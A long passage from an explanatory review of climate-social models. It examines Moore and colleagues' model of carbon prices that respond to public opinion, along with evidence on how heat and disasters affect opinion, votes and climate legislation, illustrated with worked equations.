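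The closest successor to the Climate Social Model is Dou, Zhu and Liu's *Human behavioral responses to climate change reshape climate projections*, which adds climate anxiety and distinguishes people's confidence in their own actions from their confidence in collective action. Under the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5, the coolest group of runs averaged 2.10 °C below the baseline in 2100 and the hottest group 2.76 °C above it. The largest reductions required people who became anxious easily and also had at least moderate confidence of both kinds.

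Under the low-emissions scenario SSP1-2.6, the same model's results range from 0.14 °C below the baseline to 2.41 °C above it. Most emissions have already been cut in this scenario, so changes in behaviour can lower them only a little further but can raise them a lot.

Dou and colleagues also confirm that accumulation matters. When behaviour adjusted the level of emissions each year and the adjustments did not accumulate, temperatures stayed fairly close to the baseline, and it made little difference whether people began responding in 2010 or 2030. When behaviour changed the rate at which emissions grew or fell, an earlier start made the cool runs cooler and the hot runs hotter.

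All of these models assume that warming tends to make mitigation more attractive. Li, Lenzen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behavioral feedbacks to climate mitigation under intensifying disasters* that escalating disasters might instead undermine mitigation, partly through conflict.

### Parameters that nobody estimated

The main weakness of the Climate Social Model is that its builders varied the social parameters without estimating them. They tried perceived norms and perceived control at values from 0 to 1, and had no survey data on which values describe real populations. The number of runs that end at a given temperature therefore can't be used to estimate how likely that temperature is. Bury and colleagues likewise call their own social parameters "more speculative" than the climate ones and give them wide bounds.

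A feedback estimated from data can be much smaller than the several degrees that a wide parameter sweep can produce. In *Quantifying the global climate feedback from energy-based adaptation*, Abajian, Carleton and colleagues used data to forecast how people will change their heating and cooling as the world warms, and found that these changes would lower the global temperature in 2099 by only 0.07 to 0.12 °C. This does not refute the larger figures, because it covers only one kind of behaviour, in which people look after their own comfort and don't try to cut emissions.

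Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022), in *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, answer that a sweep shows how the system could behave, but that assessing likely outcomes or informing policy would need much better data. They say such data are scarce because ideas such as trust and social norms are hard to measure, and few surveys cover the whole world or repeat the same questions year after year.

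This defence of the method is reasonable, because the sweep showed that researchers should measure norms, perceived control and the shape of the response before the rate of forgetting, which had little effect on most runs. But the sweep explored the possibilities within only one theory. Beckage and most of the original team acknowledged this in a 2020 essay, *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, and added that they had treated the world's population as one homogeneous group. They proposed that several teams build rival social models and compare them, as climate scientists do, and expected the social models to disagree with one another more than climate models do.

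The 2022 review also argues that modelling behaviour could eventually narrow the range of climate projections. That holds only once the strength of the response is known, as with g in the first section's worked example.

Modellers can estimate that strength by hindcasting, which means keeping only the parameter values that reproduce past decades. Frances Moore and colleagues did this with opinion surveys for a model that sets carbon prices. But past data may not be enough to determine the shape of the response. Bury and colleagues found no obvious fall in global emissions per person up to 2014, even though warming had by then reached about 1 °C. This is evidence against a strong early reaction to warming, but the data would look much the same whether people were going to respond late, as in the cubic form, or never.

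## Carbon prices that respond to public opinion and warming

The Climate Social Model represents people's worry about heatwaves but has no government. Three of its builders, Brian Beckage, Louis Gross and the psychologist Katherine Lacasse, later joined the economist Frances Moore and two others to build a model that also produces a carbon price. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature*, describes this model, which is still the best-known one with endogenous climate policy. Its carbon price for 2050 depends on what the public wants by then and on how readily political institutions respond, rather than being entered by the user.

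Moore told Roberts, in *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*, that fixed policy suits advice to governments, while people adapting to climate change need to know which emissions are likely. Moore, who had previously worked with versions of DICE, contrasted the two approaches in a UVA Law podcast (2022). Her model has no planner and maximises nothing, so the carbon prices it produces may be far from optimal.

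### The six components

Moore (2022), in *How to model society’s response to climate change*, describes six components, which cover everything from one person's perception of the weather to the temperature of the planet. In outline, they work as follows:

1. Cognition: people notice the weather and judge whether it is warmer than normal.
2. Opinion: some people move towards or away from supporting climate policy, because of the weather or because of the people they know.
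3. Adoption: some people change their own behaviour, for example by eating less meat.
4. Policy: the political system turns public opinion into a carbon price, which stands for climate policy as a whole.
5. Emissions: the carbon price and the changes in behaviour cut emissions below a no-policy baseline, the scenario RCP7.0.
6. Climate: the remaining emissions warm the world. This part has three stores of carbon and two temperatures, the same arrangement as in DICE.

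The new temperature then changes the weather that people notice. Other feedbacks connect the components in smaller loops.

| Feedback | How it works |
|---|---|
| Perception of climate change | Warming changes the weather, which can persuade people to support climate policy |
| Social conformity | People move towards the opinions and habits of those around them |
| Credibility | Supporters who make costly changes in their own lives become more persuasive |
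| Expressive force of law | A new law signals what is desirable and shifts opinion |
| Political interests | A policy creates groups that gain from it and lobby for more |
| Learning by doing | Clean technology gets cheaper as people install more of it, so they install still more |
| Temperature and emissions | Warming slows economic growth and increases the demand for cooling, which changes emissions |

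Moore counts eight feedbacks, while Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* counts seven. The difference may only be that conformity acts on both opinion and behaviour, so it can be counted once or twice.

The evidence for these feedbacks is uneven. Engineers have measured learning by doing for many energy technologies. Skeptical Science cites a 2019 estimate that the last feedback in the table lowers emissions by about 3% for each degree of warming. Even at 3 °C, that would be less than a tenth of the cut needed to reach zero emissions.

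The expressive force of law is much harder to measure. Law professor Michael Livermore, the UVA Law host, doubts that it is strong. The social movements that produce a new law also change opinion directly, so researchers can't easily tell how much the law added. He and Moore both mentioned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US abortion ruling, as a case where a legal change may have hardened opposition instead. Moore and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by varying the strength of this feedback between runs, down to zero in some.

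The credibility feedback bears on an old argument about whether personal behaviour matters. In *Fitting Behavior and Politics into Climate Models with Fran Moore*, a Resources podcast interview, Moore used her own diet as an example. Eating less meat barely changes emissions, but it might make her a more convincing advocate for laws that cut them substantially. In some states of the model, this effect is enough to shift public opinion, which then changes policy and causes emissions to collapse. Such states were uncommon once Moore and colleagues chose parameters they thought realistic.

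### From opinion to a carbon price

Majority support doesn't automatically produce policy in the model, because institutions have a status quo bias, a tendency to keep existing policy. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration and not the model's own equation:

Δp = k · Dˢ

Here Δp is the yearly change in the carbon price, and D is the share of people who support more climate policy minus the share who oppose it. The number k is the largest change the political system could make in a year, and s is the strength of status quo bias. If opponents outnumber supporters, the price falls by the same rule.

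Suppose 55% of people support more policy and 25% oppose it, so that D is 0.3, and let k be $10. With no special bias (s = 1), the price rises by $3 a year, or $60 over 20 years. With a strong bias (s = 3), it rises by 27 cents a year, or about $5 over the same period. Opinion surveys would give the same results in both cases, so a forecaster who knew only public opinion could be wrong about the price increase by a factor of eleven.

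Companies that profit from a carbon price lobby for a higher one. Their lobbying can make policy tighten faster, and can keep it tightening for a while even if public opinion stops changing.

Moore and colleagues model this process for the rich countries of the OECD and assume that the rest of the world follows with a lag. The length of the lag has a modest effect on warming. If the other countries produce two thirds of a world total of 40 billion tonnes a year, delaying the same cuts by ten years adds about 270 billion tonnes of emissions, or 0.12 °C at the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne. Whether those countries will follow the OECD at all matters much more. Moore lists better modelling of how countries influence one another as future work.

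### Noticing that the climate has changed

Adding even a weak feedback from warming to public opinion makes a large difference over a century, much larger than strengthening that feedback from moderate to strong.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 40% of people don't support climate policy, and each year a fixed fraction of those still unpersuaded come to support it because of the weather. If the fraction is zero, 40% of people remain unpersuaded after 80 years. At 1% a year, 18% do. At 3%, fewer than 4% do, so raising the rate to 5% can hardly change the outcome. In this example, the weather moves opinion in the same direction for decades and nothing offsets it.

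In the full model, two limits on perception can weaken the effect of warming on public opinion. One is the shifting baseline. In earlier research using Twitter data, Moore found that people adjust their idea of normal weather within about five years. The other is biased assimilation, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit one's existing opinion. For example, someone who opposes climate policy may remember cold spells and forget warm ones.

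Together they can cancel the effect completely, though either alone might not. In the first section's worked example, the world warms by 0.018 °C a year. If the weather also makes each year randomly half a degree warmer or cooler than that trend, a person who compares each year with the average of the previous five sees an average warming of only 0.05 °C, because the five-year average is centred three years earlier. A typical warm year then seems 0.55 °C warmer than usual, and a typical cool year 0.45 °C cooler.

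Suppose this person opposes climate policy and gives warm years only half their weight. The warm years then count as 0.28 °C above normal and the cool years as the full 0.45 °C below, so the weather seems to be getting colder. Without the shifting baseline, this bias would eventually stop having that effect, because after 50 years the trend would be 0.9 °C above the old normal and even the cool years would be 0.4 °C above it.

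When Moore and colleagues removed both limits on perception, nearly everyone in the model supported climate policy almost at once, but with both limits in place, opponents could remain opposed indefinitely. The public's reaction to warming in the model therefore depends heavily on two psychological tendencies unrelated to how fast the planet warms.

Moore also told Resources that the link from perceived warming to opinions about climate policy is "not necessarily well-established". Studies tend to find some association, so setting the strength of this link to zero may be too low, but it isn't absurd. If the true value is zero, policy in the model can still become stricter because people persuade each other and many already support climate policy, but it would not respond to the climate.

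### What the data could settle

Moore and colleagues adjusted the model to past data in two exercises. For the first, they used opinion surveys from nine OECD countries and data on carbon prices, covering 2013 to 2020. They had started with American surveys from Yale University but switched to a question from the Pew Research Center because Pew had asked it repeatedly in several countries. They ran the parts of the model for perception, opinion, adoption and policy from 2013 to 2020 with many combinations of parameters. In the projections, they gave more weight to the combinations that came closer to the real changes in opinion and prices.

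The second exercise used a study of Sweden, which has had a carbon tax since 1991, to estimate how much a given carbon price reduces emissions. One country's experience is a narrow basis for a global estimate, especially because Sweden already got most of its electricity from dams and nuclear reactors.

| Part of the model | Evidence | How well the data constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| How policy follows opinion | Surveys and carbon prices, 2013–2020 | Partly |
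| How a carbon price cuts emissions | Swedish study | Partly |
| How fast technology gets cheaper | Published research on learning by doing | Fairly well |
| How fast people's idea of normal shifts | Twitter data | About five years |
| How perceived weather affects opinion | Only the general match with the surveys | Poorly |
| Whether laws change opinion | Case studies | Hardly at all |

The surveys and prices constrain the parameters jointly but don't measure each one separately. The carbon price could rise by the same amount if opinion spread quickly but the government responded weakly to it, or if opinion spread slowly but the government responded strongly. Both combinations would then fit the data about equally well, although they could lead to very different outcomes later in the century.

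It is also hard to tell steady change from accelerating change over only eight years. A carbon price that rises from $5 to $7 in that time might be gaining 25 cents a year or growing by 4.3% a year. Halfway through, the two prices would differ by only eight cents, far too little to notice in real data. After 80 years, the first would be $25 and the second about $145.

Moore accepts that the historical test is limited. She told Roberts that over this short period the model "seems like it’s not going completely crazy". She also doesn't want a perfect fit, because a model forced to reproduce a slow decade exactly might be unable to produce rapid change later. This is reasonable, since countries have sometimes changed their energy use very quickly, as Britain did when it gave up coal power. But then any acceleration in the projections comes from theory and the modellers' choice of feedbacks,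 with little support from the data.

### The 100,000 runs

Moore and colleagues then ran the model to 2100 with 100,000 combinations of parameters and grouped the results into five clusters with similar paths of policy and emissions. Across the clusters, warming in 2100 ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 °C.

| Result | Share of runs | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common cluster, the "modal path" | 48% | 2.3 °C |
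| Runs that stay below 2 °C | 28% | under 2 °C |
| Remaining runs | 24% | up to 3.6 °C |
| No-policy baseline (RCP7.0) | n/a | 3.9 °C |

On the modal path, governments tighten climate policy considerably over the first two decades. Emissions peak in the 2030s and reach zero in about 2080. More than 90% of runs end with between 1.8 and 3.0 °C of warming, so the hottest cluster is rare.

Many people in OECD countries already support climate policy when the model starts, so emissions stay high only if something keeps that support from leading to cuts. Moore told UVA Law about four ways this could happen. People may talk mostly to those who agree with them, so that opinion stops spreading. Governments may ignore the public. Shifting baselines and biased assimilation may keep opponents from noticing the warming. Finally, clean technology may stay expensive, in which case even a high carbon price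 achieves little and a forecaster who tracks only policy would miss the problem.

In UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Moore explained that a slightly more responsive political system, or slightly more public support, can sometimes set off feedbacks that lead to very different emissions for the rest of the century. She doesn't claim that the model can predict when such a tipping point would occur.

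Moore and colleagues were most surprised that emissions on the model's modal path in 2030 and 2050 are close to what countries have pledged under the Paris Agreement. They did not use the pledges to build or calibrate the model. The match is an encouraging sign that the model captures something about how far governments intend to cut emissions, but it is weaker evidence about what they will do. Governments also made their pledges in response to much the same public opinion that the modellers used as a starting point, so the pledges and the model's results are not independent.

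All 100,000 runs use a single climate model, with no uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The shares are therefore probabilities of different policies and technologies, even though they are reported by degrees of warming. In Hausfather's High scenario, this uncertainty means that 3.3 °C of warming could turn out to be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.4 °C. The same proportions would give the modal path's 2.3 °C a range of 1.8 to 3.1 °C, which covers most of the distance between the coolest and hottest clusters. A policy response to warming would narrow this range somewhat, as in the first section's worked example, but shifting baselines would weaken that response.

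### How unlikely is a world without policy?

Moore and colleagues conclude that the world is moving "decisively away" from the no-policy baseline. That conclusion contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The weaker claim is that the world will not warm by 3.9 °C for lack of any climate policy. Supporting it hardly requires a model of public opinion, because many governments already have climate policies. Hausfather calculates that keeping the policies of 2025 would lead to 2.9 °C of warming. Those policies therefore account for about 1 °C of the 1.6 °C difference between the baseline and the modal path, without any response function. The comparison is rough, because the two calculations use different climate models and assume different populations and economies.

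RCP7.0 is also about 0.4 °C warmer than Hausfather, Peters and Forster's average for no-policy scenarios, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the effect of policy, though less than using RCP8.5 did.

The stronger claim is that policy will keep getting stricter, enough to reduce warming from about 2.9 to 2.3 °C. Only the response function supports this, so the model's weaknesses matter much more for this claim.

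The modellers' choice of feedbacks is probably the most serious of these weaknesses. Moore told Roberts that "we built a model to be tippy because we were looking for tipping points". The team searched for feedbacks that could speed up climate action and left out two that could slow it down. One is a public reaction against rising energy prices. Moore thinks people may accept high prices but not sudden increases, and she expects that including this reaction would "definitely change our results". The reaction matters most in the runs with the fastest policy, because prices rise quickly enough there to provoke it. The figure of 28% of runs below 2 °C is therefore less reliable than it appears.

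The model also omits the damage that warming could do to society's ability to act. Livermore and Peter Howard have argued that migration, economic losses and social disruption could weaken governments and international cooperation, which would bring more warming and damage. Moore agreed that a model with this feedback could split into two kinds of future, with the world trapped in one of them. Including the feedback would produce more runs with high warming.

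Conversely, the model may overstate warming in worlds where removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes cheap, because it omits that technology. But offsetting a failure of climate policy would take an enormous industry, and governments that had given up on cutting emissions would have little reason to pay for one.

Status quo bias in the model is symmetric, so institutions resist repealing a policy as much as they resist strengthening it. Real legislatures may find it easier to abolish a tax than to introduce one, in which case each change of government puts earlier progress at risk. Repeal may also be harder, because the people who benefit from a law will defend it. A forecaster would need to know which is more common, but the years from 2013 to 2020, when opinion and carbon prices both rose slowly across the OECD, contain little evidence about reversals.

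Each run also keeps the same parameters for about 80 years. A political system that ignores the public in 2025 is just as unresponsive in 2095, and people's willingness to trust evidence that contradicts their opinions never changes. This probably makes some extreme outcomes too common, because good and bad periods can't offset each other within a run. It also excludes histories in which a responsive system stops responding to the public halfway through the century.

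Roberts objected to using a single number for policy. Explicit carbon prices, the only ones in the calibration data, are a small part of what governments do. Moore replied that nobody had added up the implicit price of all the world's fuel-economy standards and renewable energy rules, many of which also have other purposes, such as cleaner air. She argued that getting the rate of change right mattered most. The measured price tracks that rate if governments use different instruments in steady proportions, but if they move from carbon taxes to subsidies, it can stall while policy gets stricter.

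A carbon price is also an imperfect measure of what the public wants. *Culture Mediates Climate Opinion Change* (2025), from a team that overlaps with Moore's, reviews evidence that many more people support climate policy in general than are willing to pay for it. Carbon taxes are less popular than many alternatives. A rise in support might therefore lead to more subsidies for electric cars without changing the carbon price.

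None of this makes a return to the no-policy baseline likely, but it does make the model's percentages less reliable. The omitted feedbacks would mostly add warming, so 2.3 °C is better understood as the outcome if public support continues to lead to stricter policy, rather than as a neutral central estimate.

### Opinion and carbon prices since 2022

Speaking to UVA Law, Moore proposed testing her projections by watching carbon prices over the following ten years or so, because they rise quickly in the near term in the more hopeful runs. She meant carbon prices worldwide, not only in the United States, and measured broadly enough to include the cost of regulations. Emissions are a worse guide because they respond more slowly and also depend on technology. At the time, carbon prices in Europe and California were rising fast.

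The record since then is mixed. The price of a permit in the European Union passed €100 in February 2023 and then fell by almost half within a year. Permit prices also fall when gas gets cheaper or factories close, so the drop doesn't show that the policy became weaker. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025. But carbon pricing has spread from about 23% of the world's emissions in 2022 to 28% in 2025 by the World Bank's count, partly because China extended its carbon market to heavy industry. This looks more like uneven expansion than the rapid tightening in the hopeful runs.

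Public opinion is also hard to interpret. According to *Culture Mediates Climate Opinion Change*, 87% of European Union residents considered climate action a top priority in a recent European Commission survey, compared with 37% of Americans in 2023, who ranked it 17th of 21 national issues. These surveys used different questions from the Pew series, so they can't show whether support has risen or fallen since the calibration ended. They suggest that an average across OECD countries can hide large differences between them.

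The model's central estimate also depends on when its builders took their measurements, which was during years of slow but fairly steady growth in support. Moore told Resources that if her team had done the same analysis 10 or 15 years earlier, it would almost certainly have projected substantially more warming, because support and carbon prices were lower then. By the same reasoning, a decade of falling support would raise the projection again.

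Later research has concentrated on public opinion. *Culture Mediates Climate Opinion Change* divides people into supporters, opponents and a neutral group, and anyone changing sides has to pass through the neutral group first. For people who rely on personal experience alone, the supporters S and opponents O change as

dS/dt = ρ[rN − (1 − Pₛ)²S/r]

dO/dt = ρ[N/r − r(1 − Pₒ)²O]

where N is the neutral share and ρ is the speed at which people reconsider. The ratio r compares the risk people see in climate change with the economic cost they see in preventing it. Pₛ and Pₒ measure how polarised the two camps are, from 0 to 1.

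If people think the risk is twice the cost (r = 2) and neither camp is polarised, opinion settles at 76% support, 19% neutral and 5% opposed. If the opponents' polarisation rises to 0.75, support and opposition settle at 44% each, even though neutral people still see the risk as twice the cost. Polarisation has such a strong effect because it makes opponents both discount the evidence of climate risk and reconsider more slowly.

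The full version adds the influence of other people, which weighs more in collectivistic cultures, where people give priority to the views of their group. Over 20 years, the dominant opinion changed in 20% of simulations. Most of these had an individualistic culture and a high perceived climate risk, and none had a collectivistic culture. The modellers say they want to explore how opinion changes, not predict it, so the 20% is not an estimate of how likely a change is. They also hold r constant, so two decades of worsening weather do not make anyone in the model more worried.

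Even so, the result matters for the assumption that the rest of the world follows the OECD. If opinion in some large countries changes mainly when the whole group changes, and hardly responds to weather, a rule fitted to nine rich countries could be wrong about the timing of most future emissions cuts. Governments in those large countries might also act for reasons largely unrelated to opinion, such as air pollution or profits from exporting solar panels.

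Shin (2025), a review of opinion models that include climate change, also describes models of misinformation and of the algorithms that decide which news people see. Misinformation and these algorithms could both widen the gap between the weather people experience and what they believe about the climate. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the Coupled Climate-Social System*, a conference paper from April 2026, revises the opinion component of Moore's model. It uses the Receive-Accept-Sample model from political science, in which people receive political messages, accept those that fit their existing views and answer surveys with whatever comes to mind. Opinion then depends partly on which messages politicians and the media send. A party that changed its position on climate change could move its voters in either direction, regardless of the weather.

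Moore has said that her team needed more expertise in political science and law. The working group that developed the model included ecologists, specialists in feedback models and a psychologist, so the model represents individual behaviour in more detail than government. It represents laws, lobbying and elections only through a few parameters of its policy component, and these parameters are among those that affect emissions most.

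## Whether warming or organised interests drive climate policy

In Moore and colleagues' model, hot weather leads some people to support climate policy, and governments act on that support. Researchers have tested both steps against surveys, elections and records of legislation. They mostly find that heat and disasters change opinion slightly and temporarily, and they have struggled to find any effect on laws. Many political economists therefore look instead for the causes of climate policy in elections, lobbying, energy supplies and the price of technology.

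### Weather and opinion

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change* (2022) pools 302 studies and finds a correlation of 0.098 between experiencing climate change and being aware of it. Experience could therefore account for about 1% of the variation in awareness (the square of the correlation). Unusual temperatures correlated significantly with awareness, while many other events had little or no correlation. Correlations were higher in studies that asked people to report their own experience. This may be partly because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to describe a storm as an example of climate change.

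A small average effect can hide a strong reaction among a few people. Gazmararian and Milner argue in *Experience and self-interest* that people respond to the weather when they have a lot to lose from warming. They matched 148,712 survey respondents in 137 countries to local records of heat and other climate shocks. A one-standard-deviation increase in these shocks raised the chance that someone named climate change as a top risk in daily life by 0.54 percentage points. The effect appeared only in the places most vulnerable to climate change, and it was strongest in democracies and among people whose income depends on the weather. The shocks didn't make people more afraid of risks unrelated to the climate, so a general rise in anxiety is an unlikely explanation.

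Gazmararian and Milner also used a survey of the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Extreme heat raised support for climate policy by 2 percentage points and wildfires by 4, again only in vulnerable places. The change lasted up to two years, but the survey covered only four years, so it could not have detected a much longer effect.

A responsive model's results depend heavily on how long the effect lasts. In the previous section's illustration, 1% of the remaining doubters permanently changed their minds each year because of the weather, so support kept growing for decades. If each heatwave instead adds 2 points to support that fade within two years, even a heatwave every summer would only keep support a few points above where it started.

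The floods that killed more than 180 people in Germany in July 2021 had even less effect. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* (Hanno Hilbig and Sascha Riaz, The Journal of Politics) used surveys of over 600,000 Germans and the results of the federal election two months later. Compared with elsewhere, concern about the climate and support for the Greens barely rose in flooded areas. Even in the worst-hit region, the swing to the Greens was only about two percentage points larger than in unaffected counties of the same state. The flood did help incumbents who promised money for rebuilding.

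This design compares flooded towns with dry ones, so it misses any effect the floods had on the whole country through television. The Greens did gain nationally just after the floods, but the gain disappeared within weeks. A separate study of the same floods, described in Climate Matters' *Linking climate and extreme weather*, also found that the people affected did not necessarily support climate measures more.

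Party loyalty accounts for some of the variation. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger studied Californian votes on costly environmental measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 points among people living within five kilometres of a recent fire, but not in Republican areas. Other researchers have found that Republicans do respond to the weather. Gazmararian and Milner add that partisanship alone can't explain an average effect of zero, since many people have no strong views on the climate.

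### From opinion to votes

*Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) compares neighbourhoods within the same congressional district from 2000 to 2020. Voters in a district choose between the same candidates, so differences between candidates can't explain why its neighbourhoods voted differently. The paper counts a day as extremely hot if it was at least two standard deviations above the 1959–1999 average for that date. About eight more such days in a year raised the Democratic margin by 0.9 points, while a rise of 1.75 points in the share of local jobs in high-carbon industries lowered it by 0.6 points.

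These effects are real, but ordinary politics easily outweighs them. Between 2018 and 2022, the national margin in House elections moved more than ten points towards the Republicans.

Bombardini and colleagues projected American politics to 2050, letting candidates adjust their positions as voters changed. Under the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5, rising temperatures add 1.4 points to the average Democratic margin, and the party holds four more House seats than in 2022. The chance that the median member would vote for a carbon-pricing bill rises from 63% to 72%. The increase is not larger partly because Democratic candidates respond to climate shocks by moving towards the centre.

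Even that nine-point increase is probably too high, because it depends on the now-retired SSP5-8.5 scenario, which a figure note in the paper labels "business as usual". Under a low-emissions scenario, the temperature effect on the margin falls to 0.8 points. The projection also treats warming as fixed, so a carbon price that Congress adopted in the model would not reduce it.

European studies agree that heat affects votes but disagree about which parties gain. Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change experiences raise environmental concerns and promote Green voting*, found that unusual heat and dry spells increased environmental concern and Green votes in European Parliament elections. The effect was stronger in cooler regions and also depended on regional income. They interpret this dependence on income to mean that experiencing climate change increases support for climate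 action only when the economy is doing well.

Dueñas, Galindo-Silva and Mandel (2025), in *The centripetal pull of climate*, studied the same elections from 1989 to 2019 and found gains for liberal and social democratic parties and losses for the right. Extreme heat lowered the Green share. Their estimates seem too large to take literally. Replacing one cool day in the previous year with a warmer one would add 0.2 to 0.8 points to the liberal vote, so replacing ten would add at least two points. The direction is easier to believe, especially since liberal and social democratic parties also gave the climate more space in their manifestos after warm periods.

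### From votes to laws

Most political parties don't seem to talk more about the environment after extreme weather. In *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties’ Environmental Attention*, Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024) classified more than 260,000 press releases from European parties and found an increase only among Green parties.

The effect on legislation is just as hard to find. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, studied national, international and subnational policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that cut emissions. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?*, the political scientist Lauri Peterson also found no general trend, although well-functioning democracies did become more ambitious after extreme weather. If this is right,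 a response function may suit some countries and not others.

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, suggest a reason why a disaster might even reduce climate policy. A disaster makes people think another is more likely, which increases demand for action. But it also destroys output and forces the government to rebuild, which makes every other project harder to afford.

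Suppose a government has 10% of national output left after its fixed commitments. Rebuilding after a moderate flood takes 0.5% of output, a twentieth of what is left, and public pressure for climate policy can easily outweigh that strain on the budget. A catastrophe that takes 3% of output uses up almost a third of what is left, and the government may delay climate policy. The worst disasters could therefore lead to the fewest climate laws, even though they cause the most alarm. In the basic version of the model, a more severe storm destroys more output without making the next storm seem any more likely, which helps produce this result.

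Galanis and colleagues illustrate the idea with the storms that struck western Europe in early 1990. Concern about global warming rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies. In Luxembourg, where extreme weather that year cost 3% of GDP, concern rose by 30%. But Luxembourg was the only country where the pace of climate legislation did not increase. Over the following decade, the four countries with the most unusual number of disasters had on average 0.3 fewer climate laws than twelve of their neighbours.

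The evidence for crowding out is thin. A gap of 0.3 laws in each of four countries adds up to little more than one missing law. The comparison group also includes Britain and Germany, which the storms hit hard, because the researchers selected countries by how far their disaster counts exceeded their own historical averages. Galanis and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, not a causal test, but it does add another case in which concern rose and legislation did not follow.

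### Elections, industries and energy supplies

If the weather has so little effect on laws, the balance between industries that gain from a law and those that lose may help explain why so many countries have climate policies. The US House of Representatives passed a national emissions-trading bill in 2009, with votes from 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans, but the Senate never voted on it. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is more than the nine points that Bombardini and colleagues expect from three decades of warming and changes in employment, though the comparison is loose because the 13 points refer to enactment and the nine to a single vote in the House.

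Economic interests also need a party to represent them. About 20% of German workers are in manufacturing, twice the American share, and many of them work in polluting industries such as steel and chemicals. As Political Science Now's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* explains, this caused little political conflict while every mainstream party supported the move to clean energy. In 2016 the far-right Alternative for Germany became the only party to oppose climate policy, which gave these workers a party to vote for if they were discontented. Climate policy could therefore become contested without much change in the weather or the number of factory jobs.

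Concerns about energy security can strengthen or weaken climate policy. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, the European Union raised its 2030 target for renewable energy from 32% to 42.5%, while some members temporarily brought coal plants back into service. Cheaper technology more consistently strengthens policy. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, so governments could promise much larger emissions cuts without asking voters to pay much more.

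This makes it hard to estimate from long-run data how policy responds to warming. Temperatures, solar installations and the number of climate laws have all risen since 1990. A model relating laws to temperature alone would show a strong relationship even if governments had responded only to falling costs. Studies of sudden local shocks avoid this problem, and they tend to find small effects.

### A democracy with a climate-denying party

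*Feasible Climate Policies in a Democracy with a Climate-Denying Party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) adds elections to a detailed model of a country's industry, in which firms buy machines, hire workers and use energy. A power company builds fossil-fuel or renewable plants, which last 60 years. Every four years, a green party competes with a brown one in an election. The green party introduces whatever climate policy the modellers have given it, and the brown party cancels it.

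The green party's chance of winning is

P = 0.5 + heat + unemployment + change in unemployment + time in office

The heat term gives the green party four percentage points for each degree of global warming. The two unemployment terms penalise the governing party when unemployment is high or has risen, and the modellers set their strength using American presidential elections. The last term subtracts four points from the governing party for each consecutive term in office. A green party that has served three consecutive terms therefore loses as many points as it gains from 3 °C of warming.

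Without policy, the world in this model warms 4.8 °C by 2100. The modellers then made a high carbon tax the green party's policy and compared three political systems.

| Who governs | Warming by 2100 with a high carbon tax |
|---|---|
| The green party, permanently | 1.8 °C |
| Either party, by coin toss every four years | 3.0 °C |
| The party that voters choose by the formula above | 3.5 °C |

Elections add 1.7 °C of warming. Alternation between the parties alone accounts for 1.2 °C, and voters' judgement of the economy for the other 0.5 °C. The tax makes machines expensive to produce, so firms sell fewer of them and lay off workers. Unemployment reaches 17.6% in the first few years, compared with 4.4% without the tax, and voters turn to the brown party. The economy then recovers, demand for electricity grows, and the power company builds fossil-fuel plants that are still running decades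 later.

Other policies survive elections better. If the government uses the tax revenue to subsidise wages, unemployment stays close to normal and warming in the model reaches about 3 °C under both kinds of election. Another option combines a tax on heavy industry alone with a ban on new fossil-fuel plants that the government announces 16 years ahead. This works about as well as the high carbon tax when the green party is permanently in power, and better than that tax when there are elections, because it eliminates fewer jobs and the power company starts investing in renewables before the ban takes effect.

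The exact temperatures deserve little weight. Di Benedetto and colleagues say they are exploring how such a system behaves, not making quantitative predictions. Unlike in the model, real governments can rarely repeal a whole climate programme overnight, and most parties have some climate policy. The model also leaves out damage from warming, so unemployment has only economic causes. Voters in the model do respond to warming, but with these settings their response is too weak to protect the carbon tax. When the modellers made voters much more sensitive to heat and less sensitive to unemployment, warming still peaked at around 3 °C, because voters reacted strongly only after much of the warming had happened.

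### Values, technology and politicians who cannot commit

*The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (Besley and Persson, 2023) models people's values as changing along with the economy. Some consumers prefer green products and others don't care. Firms invest in clean technology when they expect enough green customers, and their investment makes green products more attractive, which helps green values spread. This process can also run in reverse. Politicians set policy for current voters and can't bind whoever wins the next election. An earlier version also included lobbying by firms and protests by activists.

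A simple equation, which is an illustration and not their own model, shows why the inability to commit matters. Let x be the share of people with green values, and suppose that

dx/dt = 0.5 · x(1 − x)(x − c)

where t is in years and c is the share of green consumers that clean firms need in order to grow. If x is above c, green values spread. If it is below, they decline. Say that x starts at 35% and c is 40%, so the country is slowly becoming less green. A government then introduces a subsidy that lowers c to 30%, and x begins to rise.

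It takes about six years for x to pass 40%. After that, green values would keep spreading even if a later government abolished the subsidy. But if the opposition wins after four years and abolishes it, x has only reached 38% and starts falling again. Green values could therefore spread in one country and decline in another with the same voters, technology and weather, because the first country's government lasted a term longer.

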